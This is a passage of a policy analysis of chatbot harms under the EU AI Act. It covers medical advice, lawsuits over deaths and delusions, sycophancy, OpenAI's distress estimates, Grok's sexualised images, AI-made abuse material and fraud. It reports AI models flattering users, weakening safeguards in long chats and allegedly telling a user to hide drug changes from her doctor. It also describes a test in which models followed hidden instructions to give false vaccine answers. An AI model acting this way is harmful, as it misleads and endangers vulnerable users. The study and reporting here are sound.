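ChatGPT Health also erred towards caution. It told 65% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home to see a doctor. The share was 34% when the question included test results and 95% when it did not. A less certain model sends more people to the doctor, which is sensible for an individual patient but becomes expensive when millions of people use the model.

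OpenAI opened the product to American adults in July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). No one seems to have published a repeat of the Mount Sinai test on a later version.

### Injuries that people blame on ChatGPT

Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026) reports his claim that GPT-4o advised him to stay home and limit his movement when he had dizzy spells, then told him that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous. The next day he went to hospital with blood clots in his lungs, and his doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused them.

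In October the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued over her death in February. They say GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping the drug that controlled her seizures and told her not to mention it to her doctor. According to Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*, chat logs seen by The New York Times show that she raised worries about lowering the dose at least 158 times. Her neurologist said he would never have considered it.

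Neither family has proved its case. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused Wan's death. OpenAI says ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that its newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

Both lawsuits allege that the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor at first but stopped as the conversations went on. The Oxford and Mount Sinai tests could not have caught this, because they used short conversations or single questions. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. If warnings do fade over weeks of chat, the people who rely on a chatbot most are in the greatest danger, as some of the lawsuits over suicides and delusions also allege.

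Better evidence of physical injury comes from the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the normal upper limit. For *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the same question to four chatbots in October. None repeated the mistake, though he thought their answers omitted important information. One person's informal retest is weak evidence, but it fits the general improvement in models.

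A few known cases among hundreds of millions of users could mean that serious harm is rare or that it usually goes unnoticed. If someone dies at home after a model reassures them about their symptoms, other people may never learn that they consulted it.

### Doctors with the same model

Penda Health, which runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi, first gave its clinicians automatic reminders based on fixed decision trees, but these couldn't handle the variety of cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the replacement, AI Consult, which uses a language model to check a clinician's decisions during a visit. The hard part of the design was alerting clinicians at important moments without sending so many alerts that they ignored them.

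Penda and OpenAI compared almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics, some with the tool and some without. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their patients did not report clearly better recoveries, so the study is stronger evidence that the tool improves care than that it improves health. OpenAI also has an interest in a favorable result.

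AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, one of the models that failed to help the public in the Oxford study. The results probably differed because of how people used it. A clinician examines the patient, writes down the relevant findings and can reject a bad suggestion. But Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

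### False health claims and vaccines

A chatbot can also mislead healthy people about what is good for them. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five free chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts judged about half of the answers problematic and almost 20% highly problematic. Answers on vaccines and cancer were the best, but about a quarter of those were problematic, according to The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*.

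The researchers wrote their questions to draw out bad answers, so the rates are probably higher than most users would see. But people who already believe a false claim often ask loaded questions without meaning to, and a false answer is most likely to reinforce their belief. HealthDay reports that when chatbots were asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, they often said the alternatives were unproven and then suggested some anyway.

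Models also repeat errors in the text they are given. In a Lancet Digital Health study described in Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, 20 models accepted false medical claims about a third of the time. They accepted 9% of claims written in casual internet language but 46% of those written like a hospital discharge note. This is worrying for hospitals that want models to summarise records, because one doctor's mistake could pass into every later summary.

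Getting a model to give false medical advice on purpose is easier still. In a 2025 experiment in the Annals of Internal Medicine, Modi and colleagues gave five leading models hidden instructions to answer health questions falsely and in a scientific tone, including a question on whether vaccines cause autism. Four of them, including GPT-4o, complied every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 40% of its answers. All five could presumably have written the false answers, so the difference must lie in how their developers trained them to refuse.

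The same fluency can also serve accurate information. *Conversations with AI chatbots increase short-term vaccine intentions but do not outperform standard public health messaging* (Sehgal et al., 2025) studied 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were reluctant to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. A three-minute chat raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no message. But official leaflets did at least as well, and their effect lasted at least 45 days, while the chatbots' effect had faded by day 15. The study did not measure whether parents went on to vaccinate their children.

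A short chat can shift what people say about vaccines, but the change may not last. It isn't known whether everyday chatbot use raises or lowers vaccination rates.

### Whether the risk grows with capability

The EU's definition requires a risk to be specific to the most capable models. Wrong medical advice doesn't appear to be, because better models generally make fewer medical mistakes. *Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis* compared ChatGPT-3.5 with ChatGPT-4.0 and found that misinformation fell as performance rose. A recent review, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, finds that newer models handle common factual questions acceptably but that their accuracy drops quickly for rare or complex diseases.

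The models in the worst reports were not the most advanced ones either. GPT-4o was nearly two years old when Wan died, and ChatGPT Health was using a small model when Mount Sinai tested it. Companies have a reason to give free users cheaper models, so the public may often get weaker advice than the best models could give.

But total harm also depends on how many people ask and how readily they believe the answer, and both probably rise as models improve. OpenAI's weekly number of health users grew by about half between January and July. Harmful errors per user would have had to fall by a third over those six months to keep the total from rising. Trust is harder to measure, but people stop checking a chatbot that is right 99 times in 100, so its remaining error may do more damage than the same error from a chatbot everyone doubts.

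Giving models access to medical records could reduce or increase the risk of harm. The records would supply some of the details that the Oxford participants left out, but they would also make a wrong answer sound as though it came from someone who knew the patient.

This harm probably counts as systemic only under the looser test in recital 111, which can be met through reach alone. That test leaves out the people a chatbot correctly sends to hospital, so a model could meet it even if it prevents more deaths than it causes.

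## Harm to mental health from chatbots

Some lawsuits over medical advice claim that ChatGPT's warnings faded over months of conversation. Families make similar claims about suicides and delusions. They say the chatbot kept agreeing with someone who was becoming ill, though the harm in these cases rarely comes from a factual error.

There is good evidence that chatbots flatter people and that their safeguards have sometimes failed in long conversations, but much less on how often this causes illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

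### How a long conversation could do harm

The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. Someone talks to a chatbot at length about their life.
2. The chatbot agrees too readily with whatever they say, a habit that researchers call sycophancy.
3. The person comes to rely on the chatbot and sees less of other people.
4. The chatbot's safeguards weaken as the conversation grows.
5. The person's delusions or suicidal thoughts get stronger.

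The steps can also reinforce one another. Someone who stops seeing friends has more time for the chatbot and fewer people to contradict it.

The evidence is strongest for sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, a flattering model made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that follows its users' preferences may make the problem worse. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it withdrew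 an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too eager to please.

OpenAI has acknowledged the fourth step in *Helping people when they need it most*, which says ChatGPT may correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, may give an answer that breaks its own rules. The company said it was working to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations and across separate chats.

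The evidence for the last step is mostly descriptions of individual patients. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was in touch with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the belief. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis.

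Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the medical notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. They found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. That is probably an undercount, because psychiatrists don't routinely ask about chatbots. It is also hard to tell whether the chatbot use or the illness came first, since the start of a manic episode may itself lead someone to stay up all night talking to a chatbot.

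### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), which gives these totals:

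| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs. OpenAI also warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods improved, so a later figure could differ even if users' distress had not changed.

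These are counts of distressed ChatGPT users, and they don't show how many of them ChatGPT made worse. About one in 20 American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with 800 million users will have many users who do. Some may have turned to a chatbot because they were already distressed. To show that ChatGPT caused harm, researchers would need to find that its users fare worse than similar people who don't use it.

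Some of those counted may not be in distress. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch rare cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 of every million users have symptoms of psychosis or mania, and that the detection software catches 80% of them (400) and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else (about 300). It would flag about 700 people per million, the same 0.07% that OpenAI reported, but more than 40% of them would be false alarms and it would miss 100 real cases.

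Harm depends more on how ChatGPT answers people in distress than on how many of them use it. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 27% of them, and the October version in 92%. On a similar test about suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. In a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, the latest models stayed above 95%.

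We can't multiply these failure rates by the number of people in the table. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the new tests were built around cases its models were already getting wrong, so the models fail far more often on the tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI also set the standards itself, and the clinicians who graded answers for it agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Still, the 27% is for a model the public was already using.

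### What trials have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, a joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, though many talked for less. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation: personal, non-personal or on any subject they liked.

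Participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because everyone in the trial used one and the season or the holidays could also explain both.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, and they showed small differences. For the same amount of use, people who spoke to the chatbot were a little less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also less dependent. The lower dependence does not fit the common assumption that intimate conversations make people dependent.

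The trial's most widely quoted result is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people who were already lonely used the chatbot more. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a breakup during the trial, could have made a person both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot.

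The trial is also a poor guide to the cases that end up in court. Participants used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user for less than 28 minutes. They each exchanged roughly 75 messages a week, while Bowen Wan, the woman with epilepsy in the previous section, averaged more than 1,500.

A trial of 981 people would also probably miss rare harms. If ChatGPT pushed one user in 10,000 into a mental health crisis, the trial would have only a 9% chance of including even one such person. Among 800 million users, the same rate would mean 80,000 people in crisis.

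Later trials by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, with 3,532 people in total, varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less as the month went on but grew more attached to them. Emotional conversations brought no clear benefit to mental health. This is better evidence for the third step than the MIT trial's findings on heavy use, because the researchers, not the participants, decided how the models behaved.

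Chatbots designed for therapy have had better results. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested one, Therabot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, symptoms among users with depression had fallen by about half on average, much more than among people on a waiting list.

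It is easy for a treatment to do better than a waiting list, because the people on the list know they are getting no treatment. Clinicians also helped build Therabot, and staff monitored its conversations and stepped in when something went wrong. Most people who confide in a general chatbot have no such supervision. The trial shows that a supervised chatbot can help some people. It provides little evidence about ChatGPT, but it is a reason not to assume that talking to a machine about one's feelings is harmful in itself.

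### The lawsuits and what courts have decided

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines allege that ChatGPT cut Adam off from his family, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods.

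OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that he broke its terms of use, that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at 11, and that he said people he trusted had ignored his pleas for help. The chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't judge whether the family or OpenAI has described them fairly. Earlier suicidal thoughts would not prove that ChatGPT played no part, because a chatbot can make an existing illness worse.

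In February 2026, a California judge agreed to have one court handle 12 suits against OpenAI together, including the Raines'. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) seems to be wrong in describing all 12 as wrongful-death cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a court filing that counts five deaths among the eight cases it discusses. The people who died were aged 16 to 48.

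Other cases involve delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate says ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy and convinced him that she was trying to kill him. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate's suit continue alongside a separate state case on behalf of the mother, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

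The number of suits is still growing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to make users dependent. Their main charge is that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe, which a state could prove without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

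No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a chatbot caused a suicide or psychosis. The closest case was against Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over the death of a 14-year-old. In May 2025 the judge let most of the family's claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the case was settled before the court ruled on the merits.

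Lawyers disagree about what that ruling decided. According to Mondaq, the ruling left open whether a chatbot is legally a product, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court treated it as one. This matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it wasn't careless.

Social media cases may be a better guide to what a jury would do. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that the design of Meta's and YouTube's services had harmed a minor, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. Claims of addiction alone may do less well. A federal court in New York dismissed a case against a gambling company because state law requires a physical injury.

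### Whether the harm is systemic

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists public mental health among the examples that companies must consider, but not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. According to the Code, the drafters chose the four by considering the nature and sources of each risk and "international approaches". They don't explain each omission.

Timing is probably part of the reason. The drafters finished the Code on 10 July 2025, six weeks before the Raines sued and more than three months before OpenAI published its estimates. The drafters may also have thought that other companies should deal with the problem. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU’s General Purpose AI Code* explains that they gave this reason for moving fundamental rights to an optional list in an earlier draft, arguing that the firms that build products on a model know best how people will use it.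 The argument is weaker for mental health because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot in most of these lawsuits.

The short list includes harmful manipulation, and its description mentions long exchanges in which people can't detect the influence on them. But to count, the manipulation must involve a "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or powerful people. A chatbot that simply agrees with each lonely user has no such strategy, even if it distorts many people's beliefs.

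Some of the EU legislators behind the Act objected to narrowing the list of risks. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (March 2025) argued that once a model counts as systemic because of its capabilities or reach, its maker should assess all the risks to public health, without first filtering them by severity. On that reading, a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to assess risks to mental health.

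The strongest argument against calling the harm systemic is that, as with medical advice, the harm doesn't depend on the most advanced models. A small companion app can flatter people just as well, and newer models handle these conversations better in OpenAI's own tests.

Nobody has shown that chatbots have increased suicide or psychosis across a whole population, but such a rise would be hard to detect. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so 500 more deaths caused by chatbots would raise the total by only 1%, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide. Chatbots may also prevent some suicides, and national figures would show only the net effect.

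The main argument for calling this harm systemic is its reach. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025, it changed how ChatGPT spoke to hundreds of millions of people within days, whereas a bad therapist can harm only their own patients. Because such changes happen so quickly, researchers could measure the harm by comparing hospital admissions or calls to crisis lines among ChatGPT users just before and just after an update. This would give much better evidence of cause than OpenAI's weekly counts, but researchers would need the company's help to know who was using which version.

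## Sexual abuse images, fraud and other illegal content

At the end of December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X suddenly changed what its users could do with other people's photographs. Users took advantage of the change to make millions of sexualised pictures, including some of children.

Such images fall under "illegal content" in recital 110, as do fraud and terrorist or hateful material. False political content is usually legal, so the next section covers it with political persuasion. Harm from illegal content is certainly happening, but it is much less clear how far it depends on the most capable models.

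### Why the harm takes so little capability

Making a fake nude is much easier than attacking a waterworks. It takes a photograph, a tool and a few seconds, whereas an attacker has to get through half a dozen steps to attack a waterworks, and most fail at one of them.

The tools are cheap and need no skill, whereas making a convincing fake used to require skill with photo-editing software. They start from ordinary pictures, so anyone with a school portrait or holiday photo online can become a victim. Apps that digitally undress people, often called nudification apps, are already a large business. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in 2024, he said people had visited them 200 million times in six months.

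Open-weight image models make sexual abuse images harder to stop. Since 2022 people have been able to run a good model on a home computer, remove its filters and train it further on pictures of a particular person. The images then spread through social networks and messaging apps, and a victim who gets one copy removed may find many more.

### Grok on X

Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), has its own account on X. A user could ask that account to alter someone's photo, and Grok would post the result publicly. X introduced a feature for altering real photos on 29 December, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that users asked Grok to remove women's and children's clothes in photos, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually.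 The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge in these images from 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X sued in 2023. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The CCDH used AI to help classify the sample and counted 12,995 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which would mean about 3 million sexualised images overall. About 0.5% of the sample, or roughly 100 images, were sexualised and seemed to show children, which would mean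 about 23,000 overall.

The sampling error is about 30,000 either way for the estimate of 3 million sexualised images. It is about 4,500 either way for the estimate of 23,000 showing children, which is proportionally larger because that estimate rests on so few pictures. A bigger problem is that neither figure is a count of illegal images. The CCDH didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, and a sexualised picture of a child may fall short of the legal definition of abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, therefore goes further than the estimate in writing of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and 23,000 is also a central estimate rather than a minimum.

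The New York Times separately estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. That is about 200,000 a day, close to the CCDH's figure of about 180,000 a day for women. The research group AI Forensics studied posts from 25 December to 1 January and found that more than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026).

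X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it added technical barriers to undressing people. It also banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes and blocked the feature where such images are illegal. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people after that. Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subject had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. By October, SpaceXAI had stopped people in the UK from using the app to view, make or share pornographic content.

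### What regulators have done about Grok

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, wrote to X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risk before changing its service and whether it took illegal images down quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to block the site.

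In October Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would decide whether X had complied. If it thinks X has not complied, it must first issue a provisional view and let the company respond. It has narrowed the case to illegal content, reporting and complaints because X fixed a fault that had let some users see pornography without proving their age, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

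The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA also uses the term "systemic risks", but there it means risks that arise from a very large platform, whatever model the platform runs. X is one of these platforms, with 112 million monthly users in the EU when the Commission designated it in 2023. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether it sent in a risk report before adding functions that could change those risks substantially, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). X could face a fine of up to 6% of its annual turnover. (The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 was for other breaches, such as misleading blue checkmarks.)

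In early December 2026, Vergnolle still described the EU case as a test of whether the DSA works. She asked what regulators could achieve against more contested content if they couldn't enforce the law in a child abuse case.

Other governments acted faster. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and lifted the blocks within weeks, after X promised better safeguards. Also in January, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop making such images. In February, French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider criminal investigation.

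Pressure from regulators may still have led X to act before any formal decision. X introduced its first restriction on the day of Ofcom's deadline, but by then it also faced public outrage in many countries, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

### How much abuse material analysts find

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. Its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 14%, which implies a 2024 total of about 7,000. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026, but only for still images.

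| AI-made material the IWF found | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not given |
| Still images | About 7,000 | About 4,600 | 6,310 |
| Reports containing AI-made material | 193 | 491 | Not given |

Many headlines correctly reported that videos had increased 260-fold, but the increase started from only 13 videos. Still images seem to have fallen by about a third in 2025, so the 2026 figure is a larger increase over 2025 than over 2024. If the pace of the first half of 2026 continues, the year will end with about 1.8 times as many still images as 2024.

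AI-made material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. It confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The 491 reports with AI-made material, a figure from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), are about one in 640 of that total. But the AI videos tend to be more extreme. Jacques reports that 65% of them were in the most serious category in UK law, compared with 43% of other videos.

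None of these numbers measures how much material exists. Analysts can't see what people make on their own computers and never share, or what they send in encrypted messages. They may also mistake a good fake for a photograph and leave it out of the AI count. The count can also rise simply because analysts search harder or find one large collection. To give a sense of the gap, the CCDH estimates that Grok made almost three times as many sexualised pictures of children in 11 days as the IWF found in a year, though the IWF counts only material that meets the legal definition.

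American figures need even more careful interpretation. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, received more than a million reports labelled as AI-related in 2025. Most came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in data it had collected to train AI. Amazon's reports concern photographs of real abuse that might have gone into a model, so they are almost no help in estimating how much AI-made material exists.

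### Harm to real children and to investigations

Many AI-generated images of child sexual abuse show real children, who can suffer even though the scene never happened. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that the videos often include recognisable victims. Offenders train models on images of children whose abuse is already on record, then make new scenes with them. A survivor who has spent years trying to get the old images removed may find new ones appearing.

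Other victims have never been abused in person. Report Remove is a service that helps under-18s block intimate pictures of themselves. In the first half of 2026, British children sent it 420 reports about images they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of the fakes may come from ordinary editing software, though this makes little difference to a child whose classmates are sharing the picture.

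Fakes also make it harder to find children who are being abused now. When new images appear, police try to work out who the child is and where. AI-made images are often hard to tell from real ones, according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can examine 100 new images a week, and ten of them show a child it could rescue. If realistic fakes double the number of images arriving and the team can't sort them in advance, it will reach only about five children a week. It might also dismiss a real photograph as a fake.

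Authorities can still prosecute people who make and share purely synthetic material. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in an operation across 19 countries. The operation targeted users of a site run by a Danish man who sold access to AI-made abuse images. Europol said a lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. Britain has since made it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce abuse images or to pass on such a model.

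### Fraud

In its report on 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted about 22,000 AI-related complaints, with losses of roughly $890 million. These made up about 2% of the roughly one million complaints it received that year and about 4% of the almost $21 billion in total losses.

The FBI's AI label depends on what victims write in their complaints, so the figure can be too low or too high. Most people who fall for a well-written e-mail can't tell that a model wrote it, so the FBI will miss those cases. But a complaint may also mention AI because the criminal was selling shares in a made-up AI trading program, a scam that requires no AI. The average AI-related loss was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. The difference may arise because criminals use or mention AI more often in investment scams, where people lose most, rather than because AI makes fraud more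 profitable.

Europol has not published a comparable count. In its 2025 assessment of organised crime, it says that AI is accelerating online fraud and that it expects such fraud to outgrow other kinds of serious crime. Europol sees many cases, but its judgement can't be used to estimate AI's share of fraud losses.

AI can fool people. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were fakes. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues with 101 people, 54% clicked on a link in personalised phishing e-mails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. E-mails written by human experts had the same click rate, and the rate for ordinary spam was 12%.

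Those e-mails came from models that are now more than two years old, so frontier capability doesn't limit this kind of fraud. A criminal still needs untraceable bank accounts and has to move the money before a bank freezes it, and AI helps less with these steps. Its main effect is probably to increase the number of attempts, because one person can now hold hundreds of personal conversations at once in languages they don't speak. As with the attacks on industrial plants in the first section, there is no upper limit on the number of attempts.

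### Hateful and radicalising content

Evidence on extremists' use of AI is thin. In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism reported finding more than 5,000 pieces of AI-made content in channels that extremists use, which it interpreted as early experiments. AI lets such groups produce posters and translations faster, but they never lacked propaganda, and it isn't known whether the extra material helps them recruit.

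A chatbot can also produce hateful content without an extremist directing it. In July 2025, after xAI changed its instructions, Grok spent most of a day praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks on X. A chatbot might also encourage someone to commit violence in a private conversation. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill the Queen, had told a companion chatbot about his plan, and it had encouraged him. He was also psychotic at the time, so, as with the cases of delusion in the previous section, it is unclear whether the chatbot caused his actions.

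Ofcom is also concerned about how well X removes illegal hate and terrorist posts, but doesn't distinguish those written by AI from those written by people.

### The EU ban of December 2026

Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems in the EU that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers realistic images, video and sound, according to Ta Nea's *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026). It also applies to people who use AI systems to make such material. A general image tool remains legal if it has adequate safeguards against this use. Breaking the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

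A lot therefore depends on what counts as adequate. A tool that removes clothes on request for anyone who pays would surely fail that test. But a tool that refused 99% of 3 million such requests would still make 30,000 images. The Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

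National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go straight to court. On the first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services, because people often find these apps through app stores.

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still open, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge the law, but it will be hard to enforce against sites run from outside the EU, even once every country has appointed its regulator.

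Some critics think the EU's ban on nudify apps puts too much of the burden on victims. It protects only people who are identifiable in the image, and the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz says this sets a higher threshold for protection. The researcher Silvia Semenzin would make whoever creates or shares an image prove consent, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

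Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only needed to enforce its existing ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, answers in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem through platforms. The case for relying on existing rules is strong for Grok, since X already had to assess such risks under the DSA. It is weaker for small undressing sites, which fall outside the DSA's duties on systemic risk because of their size and have no other purpose that would justify keeping them open.

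### Frontier models or image tools of any size

Most of this harm doesn't come from the most capable models, as the first section's example of a small image model suggests. Undressing sites would still work even if every frontier model refused every sexual request. Tools of this kind began to spread around 2017, years before ChatGPT.

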